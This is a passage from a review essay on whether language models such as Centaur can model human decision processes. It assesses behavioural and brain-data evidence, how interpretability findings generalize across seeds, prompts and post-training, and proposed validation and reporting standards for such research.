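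A difference in behaviour is more informative but also needs interpreting. For example, a person who switches at 200 and a model that switches at 125 could both be computing curved utilities, just with different exponents.

### What would have to match

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) described information processing at three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A person and a network could both solve the problem of weighing a larger prize against the risk of getting nothing, yet use different algorithms. They could also use the same algorithm, one with neurons and the other with matrix multiplications.

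Cognitive modelling usually requires a model to match people at the level of the algorithm, meaning the steps that lead to a decision. A network is therefore evidence for or against the theory that people compare utilities only if the network's steps correspond to people's. The network's lack of biological neurons wouldn't matter to this theory, though it would matter to a theory about brain regions. If the network and people share only the problem they solve, the network may still show which answers suit the task, but not how people reach them.

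### Centaur

The main test case is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote the sessions by hand as a text dataset called Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on it, keeping the original weights fixed and training only added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training counted only errors in predicting people's responses, not in predicting the instructions.

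The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability Centaur gave to the response the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
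|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It did better than those models in all but one experiment.

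The comparison favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's prompt contained everything the participant had done so far, so it could adapt to a cautious or an impulsive person. Some of its advantage may come from this adaptation rather than from a better account of how people decide.

The task with the new cover story is the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate two ways of learning. In the usual story, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the better alien on the blue planet pays out 30% of the time and the better one on the red planet 60%. The chance of treasure is then

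rocket that usually goes to blue: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39,

rocket that usually goes to red: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51.

A "model-based" player chooses a rocket using a mental map of the flights, while a "model-free" player goes back to whichever rocket last led to treasure. Their choices differ after an unusual flight. If the blue rocket happens to land on the red planet and the player finds treasure there, a model-free player becomes more likely to take the blue rocket again, while a model-based player becomes more likely to take the red rocket, which usually flies there.

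People vary between these strategies. When Centaur played whole sessions by itself, its runs varied in much the same way, from purely model-free to purely model-based. This test is harder than predicting a person's next choice, because Centaur had no human choices to continue from, but it still compares only behaviour.

### Brain data

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's activations with brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicted brain activity from Centaur's activations, then tested it on a held-back part of the session. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although they had trained Centaur only on behaviour.

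A second comparison used scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation with brain activity by only 0.007 on average across layers, and the gain was not statistically significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

These regressions are probes with brain activity as the target, so they have the weakness of any probe. A player's brain and a network that predicts the player's next choice both have to register which planet the rocket reached and whether there was treasure. Activity in one will then predict activity in the other even if they use the information differently. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Not Even Wrong*, using Marr's levels of analysis. They think the match reflects the task that people and Centaur share, which is Marr's first level, and reveals nothing about the brain's algorithm.

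Response times raise a similar problem. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain, and Centaur's uncertainty predicted their response times better than Llama's or the cognitive models' did. But the researchers calculated that uncertainty from Centaur's choice probabilities, so the result follows largely from how well Centaur predicts choices. It does not show that Centaur needs more processing for a harder choice.

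### Prediction is not mechanism

Orr and colleagues mainly object that Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanism. A theory of cognition rules out some behaviour. Any serious theory of memory, for example, rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur's training could fit a network to invented data showing this pattern as easily as to real data. Also, if Centaur's predictions had failed, psychologists wouldn't know whether to give up the training data, the fine-tuning method, the transformer design or some of its 70 billion parameters.

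Binz and colleagues report that Centaur is bad at predicting some non-human behaviour. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with 35%, and human participants had shown the same pattern. But this result describes Centaur after it was trained on human data, so it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection, which is about what the method could be trained to fit.

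They also point out that people and Centaur did different tasks. In one experiment, people saw colours on a screen and had to press a key for one colour and do nothing for the other. Centaur read lines of text reporting that the participant saw "colour2" and pressed X in 381 milliseconds. Nobody has given people the text version, so we don't know whether they would respond to it the same way.

Centaur may also predict choices without using the task instructions. If a participant has pressed the left button on 20 trials in a row, a model can predict the next press without knowing what the task is. Good predictions therefore don't show that Centaur used the instructions. Researchers could test this by changing the instructions to ask for the lowest payoff instead of the highest, keeping the earlier choices the same, and comparing Centaur's predictions with what people do after the same change.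 The sessions in which Centaur made all the choices itself only partly address the problem, because its training data included the two-step task with its usual instructions.

According to Orr and colleagues, the preprint by Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, while the version published in *Nature* in 2025 uses such a phrase only in its conclusion and does not press it. Even in the preprint, Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. They suggest using sparse autoencoders to look inside Centaur for hypotheses about how people process information, then testing these on people. Orr and colleagues see no route from Centaur to a theory, because a theory has to be stated in terms of mechanisms. But finding a mechanism inside Centaur and confirming it in people would be such a route.

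### The LAPITHS analysis

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains similar output in people. LAPITHS is their framework for avoiding it. They list four requirements of the standard theory of the two-step task: updating values after each outcome, planning with a map of the flights, having a memory that holds only a few items, and keeping information in memory between the first choice and the outcome. They judge that Centaur meets only the last.

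This gave Centaur 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It scored 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers and 0.96 for matching human performance. With half the weight on structure, the overall score is

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42.

The memory limit is a clear difference, since Centaur can look back over the entire session. The verdicts on updating and planning are less certain. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for updating because its weights don't change during the task, but the network could keep a running estimate of each alien's value in its activations. They gave it none for planning because it has no explicit component that stores the flight probabilities, but a trained network might compute with those probabilities without one. They inferred the answer from the architecture, although an interchange test of the kind used for causal abstraction could check it.

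They also tried to show that ordinary language models can match Centaur's predictions. Given a file describing the two-step task, five models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the file listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which no participant could know. When the researchers removed that information, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than guessing. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers estimated the models' probabilities from repeated answers, while Binz and colleagues read Centaur's directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose model can predict people as well as Centaur does from the same information.

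Da Pelo and colleagues' brain experiment has a similar flaw. Three models wrote out predicted activity for 14 brain regions, and these patterns correlated with real ones at 0.86 to 0.93. But the prompt included an example pattern, so a model could have scored well by repeating it with small changes. Doing so would have failed Binz and colleagues' test, which measured whether predicted activity in each region rose and fell at the right moments. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two results are not directly comparable. Their experiment is a useful warning about correlations across regions, but it doesn't undermine Centaur's result.

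### Do models choose as the theory of human choice predicts?

A more direct approach is to take a theory of how people decide and test the steps it proposes. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, did this in September 2026 with a theory from Bordalo and colleagues (2026). According to the theory, a shopper first places a purchase in a category, such as a treat or a routine errand, using cues like the kind of shop. The category then determines how much attention the shopper pays to quality and price:

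value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price.

A jar of jam looks like a treat in a farm shop, so α_Q rises relative to α_P and the expensive jam becomes more attractive. The reverse happens in a convenience store.

The researchers gave 12 language models choices between a standard and a premium version of 100 kinds of product, with cues suggesting either a treat or an errand. Every model chose the premium version more often after a treat cue than after an errand cue. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose it after a treat cue.

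A cue could produce this human-like effect by adding a fixed bonus to the premium option, as steering can add a constant to the log-odds of the lottery. To test whether attention changed instead, Sun and colleagues varied the price and the described quality separately. They could measure this in ten of the models, with five types of cue each. A treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of the 50 combinations. About 25% would have fitted the prediction if each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random.

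Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from people's. Their evidence is stronger than a difference in switch points would be, because the theory predicts the direction of both changes whatever the shopper's tastes. But it depends on the theory being right about people. The researchers took its predictions from earlier research and did not ask people the same questions. That comparison matters because individual people might also fail to show both changes for every cue.

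### When the model chooses its own goals

Most experiments in this literature give the participant a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players set their own. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions to brew, guessed its ingredients, and then learned whether the guess was right. After 144 turns, players took a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur.

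People typically worked out several recipes and then practised them in rotation. They brewed the chosen potion correctly on 40% of turns and scored 64% on the final test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during the game but worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep using it. Gemini came closest to people but chose less varied goals.

Centaur did worse than people during the game and switched goals more often. Training on human choices therefore didn't make it choose goals as people do in this new task. The format may be part of the problem, since Centaur often gave invalid answers and the researchers had to ask again. People also played with pictures, while the models read text. To check whether this difference mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.4 play the same online game as people, and their conclusions did not change.

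### From a model's behaviour to a theory of people

Centaur can help psychologists improve their theories even if its internal process differs from people's. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether four experts had rated each one positively. Some experts were more reliable than others. From the data, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. The researchers turned this hypothesis into a formula that fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur.

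They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. Counting ratings gives each expert a weight of 1, and following the best expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If σ is the share of the second strategy, the combined weights are

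1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ, 1 − 0.875σ.

Suppose only the best expert likes one product and only the two least reliable experts like the other. The strict rule picks the second product, by two ratings to one. Under the combined rule, the first scores 1 and the second 2 − 1.625σ, so the first wins if σ is above about 0.62. The new formula fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. On a measure where lower is better, the new formula scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the earlier formula 181.7.

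This procedure uses Centaur only to show which human choices are predictable, then tests the new formula by its fit to human data, so Centaur does not have to think like a person. The formula's fit is somewhat inflated because Binz and colleagues found the pattern and scored the formula on the same dataset. Data from new participants would provide a better test.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for such hints about human decisions in a model's activations as well as in its predicted choices. They group sparse autoencoder features that respond to similar tasks into "parcels", named after the regions on brain maps. In Gemma2-2B this gave 270 parcels. Suppressing the parcels they had linked to an ability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did, which is evidence about the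 model.

The researchers used the parcels to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The predictions had a correlation of 0.407 with the real activity, compared with 0.367 for the best alternative, so they explained roughly 17% of the variance rather than 13%. The researchers say their comparisons don't imply biological equivalence.

They then looked for signs of decision strategies in the parcels' activity while language models simulated human behaviour, and used these to revise standard models of human choice. They report that the revised models predicted held-out human behaviour better. This supports the revisions as descriptions of people, regardless of how the ideas for them arose. To find out whether the parcels helped, one could compare these revisions with others based only on the language model's predicted choices, as in Binz and colleagues' example.

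### Human pathways are not validated either

Defenders of language models can reply that psychologists have not validated human decision pathways either. In the experiment with expert ratings, for example, Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple strategies rather than adding up the ratings with a weight for each expert. But their final formula is also a weighted sum of the ratings, and it differs from the original study's weighted strategy only in its weights, which depend on σ. The choices alone can't show whether a person mixes two strategies or uses a single set of weights.

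This objection succeeds against some of the criticism of Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues took their requirements from a theory of how people learn, and Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov took their predictions from a theory of how people shop. If either theory is wrong about people, a network that departs from it may be no less humanlike.

Human participants belong to the population that a claim about human decisions describes, but a language model does not. If a psychologist finds that people switch at 125 and wrongly attributes this to a curved utility function, the switch point is still a fact about those people, and a good sample lets the psychologist generalise it to others. Even a perfectly described pathway in a language model is a fact about the network until someone gives a reason to expect it in people.

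Psychologists can also test human pathways by intervening, though less precisely than researchers can in a network. Da Pelo and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on planning in the two-step task when their working memory is overloaded. This result supports the claim that planning depends on working memory, and a model's good fit to ordinary choices can't provide the same support.

### Rats and language models

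Trott's comparison of language models with laboratory rats suggests what might count as a reason to expect findings about a model to apply to people. Rats and people inherited much of their brain structure from common ancestors, so when researchers find that a circuit in a rat's brain does a particular job, they have some reason to look for a counterpart in people. They still have to test for it, and findings in rats often fail to carry over.

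Language models share no evolutionary ancestry with people. They learn from text that people wrote, which is a good reason to expect them to produce similar sentences, but a weaker reason to expect them to use the same steps to produce those sentences. Two systems can independently arrive at the same algorithm if it is the best way to solve a problem they share, but researchers would need to show that this has happened for each task.

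For the lottery, researchers could test the model's hypothesis by offering people the version with a 25% chance of winning. The curved utility predicts that people will switch at 312.5, while the two-and-a-half-times rule predicts 125. If people switch near 312.5, their choices are evidence against the rule and for the utility.

A model can also show that a mechanism is sufficient for a behaviour, or that a supposed cause is not necessary. Economists often attribute the effects of context on human choices to limited attention or mental effort. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov found that more capable language models were not consistently less affected by context, as one might expect if that were the only possible cause. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was about three times as sensitive to contextual cues as the 4-billion-parameter version, and letting Qwen 3 models reason before answering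 did not reduce the effect. This suggests that context effects can arise without a human-like shortage of attention, but it does not establish what causes them in people or in the models. To show that a particular mechanism is sufficient, researchers would have to identify it inside a network and confirm that it produces the effect there, but they would not have to find it in people.

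## Whether a finding holds for other prompts, models and versions

Before psychologists apply a mechanism found in one language model to people, they need to know whether it also holds in other language models. Suppose a researcher shows that an attention head in one Llama model moves the safe amount to the position where the model answers. That head may not do the same if a colleague rewords the lottery, uses a different model or installs an update. Few studies check this. Most circuit analyses cover a single model, often at a single point in its training, according to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026).

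### What counts as the same mechanism

A head's number can't be used to find its counterpart in another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. The lottery examples here are invented.

| Correspondence | What a researcher might claim about two models |
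|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that carry the safe amount to the last token |
| Position | In both, these heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Development | In both, they appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relation | In both, they feed the heads that write the answer |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in similar regions of the space of possible weights |

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary. The others help researchers predict where to look, and agreement on several of them makes it more plausible that two mechanisms are the same. Theories of human decisions usually describe steps and their order, so function and relation matter more to cognitive modelling than layer numbers.

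### Other random seeds and sizes

Trott tested position and development on a very simple mechanism, heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The test used Pythia, a family of open research models. Its developers trained nine copies of each of the four sizes Trott used, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different random seeds and so different starting weights. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention a head pays from token *i* to token *j*, the head's score is

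*R* = average of *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) over all tokens after the first.

Trott computed the score on ten short stories at 16 points in training. In all four model sizes, high-scoring heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, after training on about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more sharply. The curves of the highest score over training correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The shared timing is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise once would correlate highly.

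The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott deliberately chose an easy case and measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the answer.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar pattern for a task closer to psychology, working out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. Copies of Pythia-14M trained with different random seeds improved in similar ways, but their key heads were in different layers. The answer to Trott's earlier question, at what depth a network separates the two meanings of "bank", may therefore depend partly on the random starting weights. The network could still separate these meanings consistently before or consistently after it separates nouns from verbs, but a researcher would have to check several seeds.

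A mechanism found in every seed tested may still be missing from others. If it appears in all *n* models of a random sample, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of models that have it is 0.05^(1/*n*), or 72% for nine models. Trott points out that published models aren't a random sample, because developers build them for their own research or commercial purposes.

### Other wordings of the same task

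Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer or the circuit behind it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traces how models rate texts from 1 to 5, for example on grammar, and repeats the tracing with paraphrased prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The paraphrase comparison uses the 200 strongest connections and measures overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

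| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same set of prompts | 65% to 80% |
| Original and reworded instruction | 54% to 75% |
| The same, with field labels also renamed ("Sentence" to "Input") | 42% to 56% |
| Different judgment tasks | 24% to 49% |
| Random connections | 0.7% to 5% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the circuits are robust to wording. That seems fair for Qwen, since rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using different examples did, but Gemma's circuits overlapped by only 54% to 55%. When the researchers renamed the labels, some circuits resembled the originals no more than circuits for different tasks resemble each other.

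A circuit can also depend on the answer format. When Gemma judged grammar on a five-point scale and then with a yes or no, only 3 of the 17 heads the researchers analysed took part in both. Likewise, a circuit for a lottery question answered with A or B could consist largely of heads that help produce a letter.

Some changes of wording affect whether the model uses the mechanism at all. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models 2,000 sums in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian. For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of feed-forward units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The overlap between the digit circuit and the word circuits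 averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means that two circuits of equal size share about a quarter of their units. Random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

On individual sums written in words, models that made little use of the digit circuit almost never got the answer right, while those that used it were right more often, but not reliably. A researcher who has traced a decision about "50 tokens" therefore can't assume that the same units handle "fifty tokens".

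Transfer to new tasks is also uneven. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. With one exception, the circuits worked in two of three new set-ups. In the third, where both the sentence openings and the expected completions were new, the circuits failed even when the full models could still do the task.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task because the number of possible prompt templates is unlimited. But different connections don't always mean a different mechanism. In one experiment, *CircuitSteer* (2026) replaced the comparison texts used to find a circuit with unrelated web text. The new circuit's connections had an overlap of only 0.07 with the old one's, but the two circuits gave similar steering directions with similar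 effects. On a second task, the same substitution made the method fail completely. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), three paraphrases of a question about the emotion in a story changed Llama3-8B's activations in much the same way. Claims about what the model represents may therefore generalize better across rewordings than claims about exactly which connections it uses.

### The same model after further training

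Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to act as an assistant. Post-training usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Later updates can change the weights again.

The most important heads mostly stay the same after post-training. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave models from three families false statements, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and tested whether the models followed them or relied on what they had learned in training. The most important heads in the base model and its post-trained version overlapped by 0.60 to 0.82, depending on the family, and the most important connections by 0.39 to 0.61.

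Behaviour changed far more than this overlap suggests. Base models followed the false statement in 65% to 87% of cases, and post-trained models in 22% to 37%. When the same falsehood appeared in a longer, plausible passage, the post-trained models followed it 88% to 99% of the time. Knowing which heads matter is not enough to predict what a model will do, because post-training can change how strongly those heads act.

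*Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes trained on base models on the post-trained versions. The probes lost little accuracy when they read activations at the tokens of a text, but they transferred only partially at the position where the answer forms, which is where Fan and colleagues trained their lottery probe. This evidence only partly supports Pandere and colleagues, who expect probes and steering methods built on base models to transfer directly to post-trained versions.

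A small update to a model can make a probe perform worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Standard probes lost about 8 to 10 percentage points after light fine-tuning to make Qwen2.5-3B refuse harmful requests. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision, without fine-tuning, caused no comparable drop. The information a probe detects usually remains in the model after an update, though. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the updates had mainly changed the direction along which the model stored the information.

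Other tools transfer with similar exceptions. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors for mathematics kept some of their benefit in most transfers between related models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also worked on its post-trained version, except in the deepest layer tested. That model generates text differently from the models discussed so far, but *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) also found that post-training changed Gemma-2-9B mainly in its later layers, and only when the input was an instruction.

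### Following one mechanism through training

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed a single mechanism through the stages of post-training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and looked at cases where the cue changed a correct answer to the suggested one. In three of five models, setting eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers, while random sets of eight restored at most 8%. The same heads had this effect for four types of cue.

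The mechanism was already present in the base models, and reinforcement learning strengthened the cue's effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues took two models and, for each, swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this training. The swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

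For one model, the first control tests failed the standard the researchers had set in advance. Some of the random sets of layers included a layer with an important head, and swapping those sets also had a large effect. The researchers then ran 20 new random sets per model that avoided such layers, and each moved the effect by less than 30% of the difference. This is good evidence that changes in attention account for much of the increase, although that important head may account for part of it. The experiment also required publicly available versions from each stage of training, which few developers release.

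Two models built on the same base can respond differently to the cues. Meta's post-trained model and Tulu-3 both start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but the cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's model than in Tulu-3.

### Models behind an interface

All these internal tests require the model's weights. With a closed model, an outside researcher can change the prompt and collect answers. If the company allows it, the researcher can also read token probabilities or fine-tune the model, as Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o. Such tests can refute a proposed procedure, as the lottery with a 25% chance of winning could refute the curved utility. Outside researchers can still do behavioural characterisation and calibrated human simulation, but they cannot get most of the evidence that cognitive modelling needs.

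Even behavioural results are hard to repeat. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies can change a model without changing its version name. OpenAI provides a fingerprint that reveals some changes, but researchers can't use it to go back to the earlier system. The paper also describes a check of 85 software engineering papers about language models, 18 of which had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Incomplete materials explain many of these failures, so not all of them can be attributed to changes in the models. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't repeat even the behavioural tests.

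An open-weight model is an imperfect substitute for a closed one. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and even if they caught up, they could get the same scores by different procedures. Developers working from the same base can produce models that differ as much as Meta's and Tulu's, so a result on Llama can hardly validate a claim about Claude.

Researchers can still use a finding from an open model to decide what to test in a closed one. If the same few attention heads carry four types of cue in the closed model too, a version that is more easily misled by one type should usually be more easily misled by the others. Outsiders can check this through the model's interface. A positive result would be consistent with a shared mechanism, but training could also produce it by strengthening separate mechanisms together.

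### Keeping a model available for testing

The most dependable remedy is to study archived open-weight models. Trott's experiment covered four sizes, nine seeds and 16 points in training, or 576 saved models, and ran on a 2022 laptop. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effort needed to study current systems. Tulu-3 (up to 70 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (up to 32 billion) have public versions from several stages of post-training, but studying them takes far more computing power. Because an archived model never changes, it gradually becomes less like the models people use.

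A researcher can easily fix the version of a downloaded model by recording its name, settings, numerical precision and checksum (a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does). Baltes and colleagues caution that identical settings don't always give identical output, partly because of rounding differences on graphics processors. Fan and colleagues' Llama model had a different switch point when they ran it at another precision and with another answer format.

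Companies could offer supervised access to closed models by running an outsider's analysis on their own systems and returning only the results. Anthropic's own researchers ran the internal tests on Claude described earlier, while Singh and colleagues had to test the idea on open-weight models. Supervised access would suit a planned test of a known candidate, such as patching one head on a fixed list of prompts. Finding the candidate takes many rounds of looking at activations, so it would need much broader access. The company would also have to keep the weights after withdrawing the model from public use, or nobody could check the result later.

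Researchers with access to the weights can repeat the validation after each update. For a probe, they record new activations on the labelled prompts and fit it again, which usually takes little computation. Retracing a circuit is more work. Feldhus and colleagues used roughly 100 to 500 pairs of prompts per task, and each pair required a forward and a backward pass through the network to estimate the effects. Confirming a known circuit can take less work. Asiaee's certificate for the name task used 102 tests. Researchers should measure the size of the effect again as well as its location, because an update can change the decision even if it still depends on the same heads.

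## What a workable validation standard would contain

Researchers have to agree on what a validation includes before they can repeat it after each model update. A complete standard would cover the wording of claims about a model's decisions, tests of the model's internals, and human data when people are the target of the research. Several proposals cover parts of this, but none covers all of it.

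### Workflows and reporting checklists

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out six stages: define the goal, validate the instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the results, and report them within their limits. The goal comes first because it determines how much evidence the researcher needs. Lin requires causal interventions, such as ablation or activation patching, only for cognitive modelling. Researchers who want to characterise a model's behaviour also need evidence about how it arrives at its responses, but they can get it by making small, targeted changes to the prompt. Lin recommends such evidence for human simulation but does not require it.

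Lin also has a rule for naming what a test measures. The default name describes the measured behaviour, as in "response-organization tendency". A hedged name, such as "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns", requires an argument that part of the human theory carries over to models. The plain word "conscientiousness" requires evidence that the test measures the same thing in models and in people. In the lottery, the default name would be "a switch point of 125", and calling the result "risk aversion" would require that same evidence.

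This rule ties the required evidence to the wording of the claim, which works better than tying it to the type of study. A behavioural study that calls a model risk-averse is partly explaining the model's behaviour. Lin's requirements would still treat interventions as not applicable to that study, because they assume that behavioural characterisation describes what a model does and not why it does it.

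Reporting checklists require less than such a standard would. In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced GUIDE-LLM in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel* page, 80 researchers from psychology, economics, political science and other fields developed it. Researchers fill in each item with brief details of how they used a model, separately for each model if they used several for different purposes. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) contains a longer list for biomedical studies, with 19 main items and 50 subitems.

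Baltes and colleagues wrote eight guidelines for software engineering that distinguish what authors must do from what they should do, depending on the type of study. One guideline is to include an open model as a baseline. They also cite a review of 72 security and software engineering papers. Every paper had at least one pitfall specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls.

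Checklists make such problems easier to spot, but a researcher can disclose everything and still have no evidence about a pathway. For example, they could report the model version, prompt and temperature and still mistake a fixed cut-off for risk aversion.

### Scoring an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose judging any account of a network's internals on five dimensions:

- whether the importance it gives to each component matches the measured effect of changing that component
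- how much of the behaviour it covers
- whether it survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether it helps people predict what the model will do

They want researchers to report all five, including the failures, because papers often show only selected examples and omit simple baselines.

Two of their measures show why a standard can't consist of scores alone. With *M* as the measure of performance on the behaviour,

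necessity = 1 − *M*(components ablated) / *M*(intact model),

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours.

Suppose *M* is the log-odds of choosing the lottery, and ablation lowers it from 0.2 to −0.2. The probability of choosing the lottery falls only from 55% to 45%, but the necessity score is 2, as though the model had lost 200% of the behaviour. At the switch point, where the log-odds are zero, the score is undefined. Specificity depends on how many control behaviours the researcher includes. If an ablation has an effect of 2.0 on the target and 0.2 on each control, specificity is 0.67 with five controls and 0.33 with twenty.

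Barez and colleagues say that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the effects themselves alongside any ratio.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Zezheng Lin and Liu distinguish validation from identification. A patch effect of 0.8 is the measured result of an intervention. It supports the claim that a head carries the safe amount only if further assumptions hold, for example that the patch did not open a dormant route. They want every paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or a possible counterexample for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

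They take this norm from econometrics. Economists still argue about whether a study has isolated a cause, but they argue about assumptions stated in the study.

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, including several of the best known, to see whether they do the same. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state any. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, three separated them in part, and two kept them separate. Those two papers, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly about how such methods fail.

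Two coders classified 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

These counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. For the 30 papers, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so a count of zero is unsurprising. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

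Some of the coding also seems harsh. It records no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2, although they predicted which extra sentence would make the model choose the wrong name and then tested that prediction. Perhaps this did not count because it tested the proposed algorithm rather than the assumptions behind patching.

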